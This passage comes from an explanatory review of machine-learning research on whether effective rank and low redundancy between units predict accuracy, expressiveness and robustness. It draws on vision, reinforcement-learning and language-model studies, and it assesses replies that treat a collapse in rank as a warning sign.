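| Online purchases | 0.8595 | 0.8557 | 0.1645 | 0.1824 |

These are single runs, and Ma and colleagues do not claim that the greater similarity caused the improvement. In a five-day test on a music service, listening time per user rose by 7.4%, but with a p-value of 0.16 this could easily be due to chance. The evidence that overlap helped is weak. The conclusion about expressiveness is better supported, because it depends only on the algebra and on the two models having different CKA values.

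### Effective rank and accuracy

RankMe provides the best evidence that a higher effective rank goes with better performance. Garrido and colleagues trained 110 image networks with five self-supervised methods, which learn from unlabelled images. Within a single method, classifiers built on networks with a higher effective rank were generally more accurate, both on the dataset used for training and on others. Choosing training settings by the highest effective rank, without using labels, gave an average ImageNet accuracy within half a percentage point of that achieved by choosing them with labels.

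Garrido and colleagues describe high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good performance, and they advise comparing only runs of the same method. On a dataset of car photographs, for example, the networks with the highest rank from one method were not the most accurate.

Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026), in *IdEst*, repeated the selection test with three training methods and compared RankMe with intrinsic dimension. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within a cloud of data, even if the cloud is curved. The ImageNet accuracies were:

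| Training method | Range among candidates | Chosen by highest effective rank | Chosen by lowest intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg | 37.5–69.1% | 69.1% | 65.5% |
| DINO | 48.4–69.1% | 63.6% | 65.5% |
| I-JEPA | 49.0–66.5% | 61.9% | 66.4% |

Selecting by effective rank picked the best candidate for VICReg, whose training objective rewards high effective rank. Compared with intrinsic dimension, effective rank did worst on I-JEPA, which learns by predicting hidden parts of an image and is less prone to collapse.

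Mordacq and colleagues found that among 33 pretrained models, those with lower intrinsic dimension tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of about −0.8. They relate this to an error bound proportional to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of training examples and d is the intrinsic dimension. With a million examples, N^(−1/d) is 0.25 for d = 10 and 0.50 for d = 20.

A representation can have both low intrinsic dimension and high effective rank. For example, points along a curve that winds equally through 64 directions have an intrinsic dimension of 1 and an effective rank of 64. Preferring low intrinsic dimension is therefore compatible with preferring high effective rank, but it contradicts the idea that good representations are high-dimensional in every sense.

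Effective rank has fared less well in broader comparisons. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, tested seven measures on 260 vision models and six datasets. Intrinsic dimension predicted accuracy most reliably, though every measure's reliability depended on the architecture and the training objective. They suggest that effective rank can detect collapse but not quality, because it counts every high-variance direction, including those that don't help separate the classes. In *Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI* (2026), ranking four models by effective rank gave a different order from ranking them by how well they detected disease.

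### Reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, have studied the link between rank and performance for years because agents' features sometimes lose rank during training. Several studies found that the two moved together. In *One Model for All Tasks* (2025), a model learning several Atari games performed worse as its effective rank fell. *R2R2* (2026) describes a training method that reduces redundancy between features. On a simulated running task, the method kept effective rank high and improved performance. In *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a new method outperformed a standard agent by the most during the first 40 million steps, when its rank was also furthest ahead.

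The new methods in these studies changed how the agents learned, which could have caused both the higher rank and the better performance. Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) examined this possibility in *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL*, using agents that learn from recorded play. They defined effective rank as the number of singular values needed to reach 99% of the total. In a narrow set of Atari experiments, with one algorithm and a few learning rates, agents with higher rank scored better. When they added other models and a wider range of settings, the relationship disappeared and almost reversed. Some changes, such as a different activation function or an extra training objective, could raise the rank without improving the score.

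Whether higher rank helps can also depend on the game. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes an extra objective that raised both rank and score in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare. The same objective could slow learning in Seaquest, where rewards are frequent, presumably because it interfered with the main task.

### Why training favours low rank

Ordinary training often finds low-rank solutions without any instruction to do so. The simplest case is a linear network with two layers of weights, a and b, for each pattern in the data. Their product w = ab should reach the pattern's strength s. If a and b start equal and small, gradient descent in very small steps gives

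dw/dt = 2w(s − w)

and w reaches half its target after a time of about ln(s/w₀)/(2s), where w₀ is its starting value. With w₀ = 0.001, that takes 0.46 units of time for a pattern of strength 10 and 3.45 units for one of strength 1. If training stops in between, the network has learned the strong pattern and almost none of the weak one, so its effective rank is close to 1.

This helps when the weak patterns are mostly noise, because the network stops before learning them, but it hurts when they contain information the task needs. Gulcehre and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Huh and colleagues arguing that low-rank features improve performance in image classification. Amsel and colleagues note that engineers can replace some trained transformer weights with low-rank versions without hurting performance, and sometimes improve it.

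A wider range of functions can therefore be a disadvantage. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiments, the design with shared keys and values plus small corrections for each head predicted text better than separate keys and values at all four model sizes. If the heads are equal in number and width, separate keys and values can represent everything that the shared design can, because each head's matrices can be set to the shared matrix plus its correction. The more expressive design had the higher loss each time:

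| Parameters | Separate for every head | Shared, with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 128 million | 2.903 | 2.893 |
| 1.2 billion | 2.530 | 2.509 |
| 2.5 billion | 2.389 | 2.376 |
| 6.3 billion | 2.319 | 2.288 |

At the largest size, even one set of keys and values for all heads did better than separate ones, with a loss of 2.304.

High rank can also accompany severe overfitting. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, repeatedly on the same eight examples. Its loss on new text ended 75% higher than that of a normally trained copy. Yet its centred outputs had an effective rank of 878, compared with the other copy's 813, and the version computed from covariance eigenvalues was 329, compared with 175. All three runs showed the same pattern. Variance had moved from the strongest direction into many weaker ones.

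### When overlap helps

Averaging overlapping units can reduce noise. Suppose ten units carry the same signal, and each adds independent noise with the same variance as the signal. Every pair then has a CKA of 0.25. If the next layer averages the ten outputs, the noise variance falls to a tenth of the signal's. Replacing nine of the units with unrelated ones would lower the mean CKA to 0, but the next layer would have only one copy of the signal, with ten times the noise variance of the average.

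Amsel and colleagues use the same idea to overcome the weakness of narrow heads. In 64 dimensions, a random head of rank 1 picks the nearer of two points only slightly more than half the time. But different heads make different mistakes, so a majority vote does much better. The vote is right about 71% of the time with 100 heads, 88% with 1,000 and 96% with 10,000. Any two of these heads choose the same point on about half of the inputs, which again gives a CKA of about 0.25. Adding up the heads' outputs does not count the votes, so the construction needs a second layer and extra input numbers that label the two points. Amsel and colleagues prove that it works for two points, but conjecture that no fixed network of narrow heads works for every number of points.

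A model with lower effective rank can also be more robust. Gulcehre and colleagues added random disturbances to their agents' observations, only during testing. An agent trained to estimate future rewards was more robust than one trained to imitate recorded play, although the imitation-trained agent had the higher effective rank. The two agents had different training objectives, so this does not show that low rank caused the robustness.

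### Replies in defence of the inference

Defenders can answer many of these cases by asking for fairer comparisons. Garrido and colleagues never proposed ranking different methods by effective rank. Kulkarni and colleagues recommend comparing it only between models with matched training settings, and alongside tests of performance. This advice is sensible, but it changes what a difference in effective rank means. Two models with the same architecture are equally expressive, so a difference in their effective rank must reflect something else, such as how they were trained.

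Kulkarni and colleagues' results give limited support to the idea that, at equal loss, a model with more directions in use will do better on new tasks. Effective rank did not reliably predict how well their models learned from additional training on Python code, or how much of their original training they forgot. It was more informative about compression. The smallest models with very low effective rank lost much more accuracy when the researchers stored their weights at lower precision, even if they had performed well before.

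The most persuasive reply is that a collapse in rank is a useful warning even if a high rank guarantees nothing. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that rank and performance are not generally linked in a simple way, but that a fall to a very small value reliably identifies agents that have failed to fit their task. *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces* (2026) found that agents could learn well with a fairly low effective rank, while agents whose learning collapsed usually showed a sharp drop. The size and speed of the change may therefore matter more than the level. Kulkarni and colleagues saw a similar contrast in two small language models. One got worse late in training as its effective rank fell abruptly, while the other reached a very low rank gradually without getting worse.

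A warning system based only on falling rank would have missed the damage in Wang's overfitted model. Wang therefore tested a monitor that responds to unusual rises or falls in rank. It detected all three kinds of damage within 10 to 60 training steps, and the direction of the change helped distinguish overfitting from the other two. But it gave an earlier warning than the loss on new text in only one of nine tests, and it raised false alarms on healthy runs. For language models, measuring that loss takes little compute and needs no labels, so effective rank is more useful for diagnosing a problem than for discovering it.

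None of these replies justifies inferring expressiveness from low redundancy, because that inference needs evidence about architectures. One kind of evidence is a proof that one design can represent a particular function and another cannot, like the theorem on nearest neighbours. Another is a count of how many arbitrary input–output pairs a design can memorise. Amsel and colleagues cite a study in which this count depended on the number of heads multiplied by their rank. By that measure, eight heads of rank 64 equal one head of rank 512. But the single head can find a nearest neighbour in 512 dimensions with high accuracy and the eight cannot, so even direct tests of expressiveness can give different results for the same two designs.
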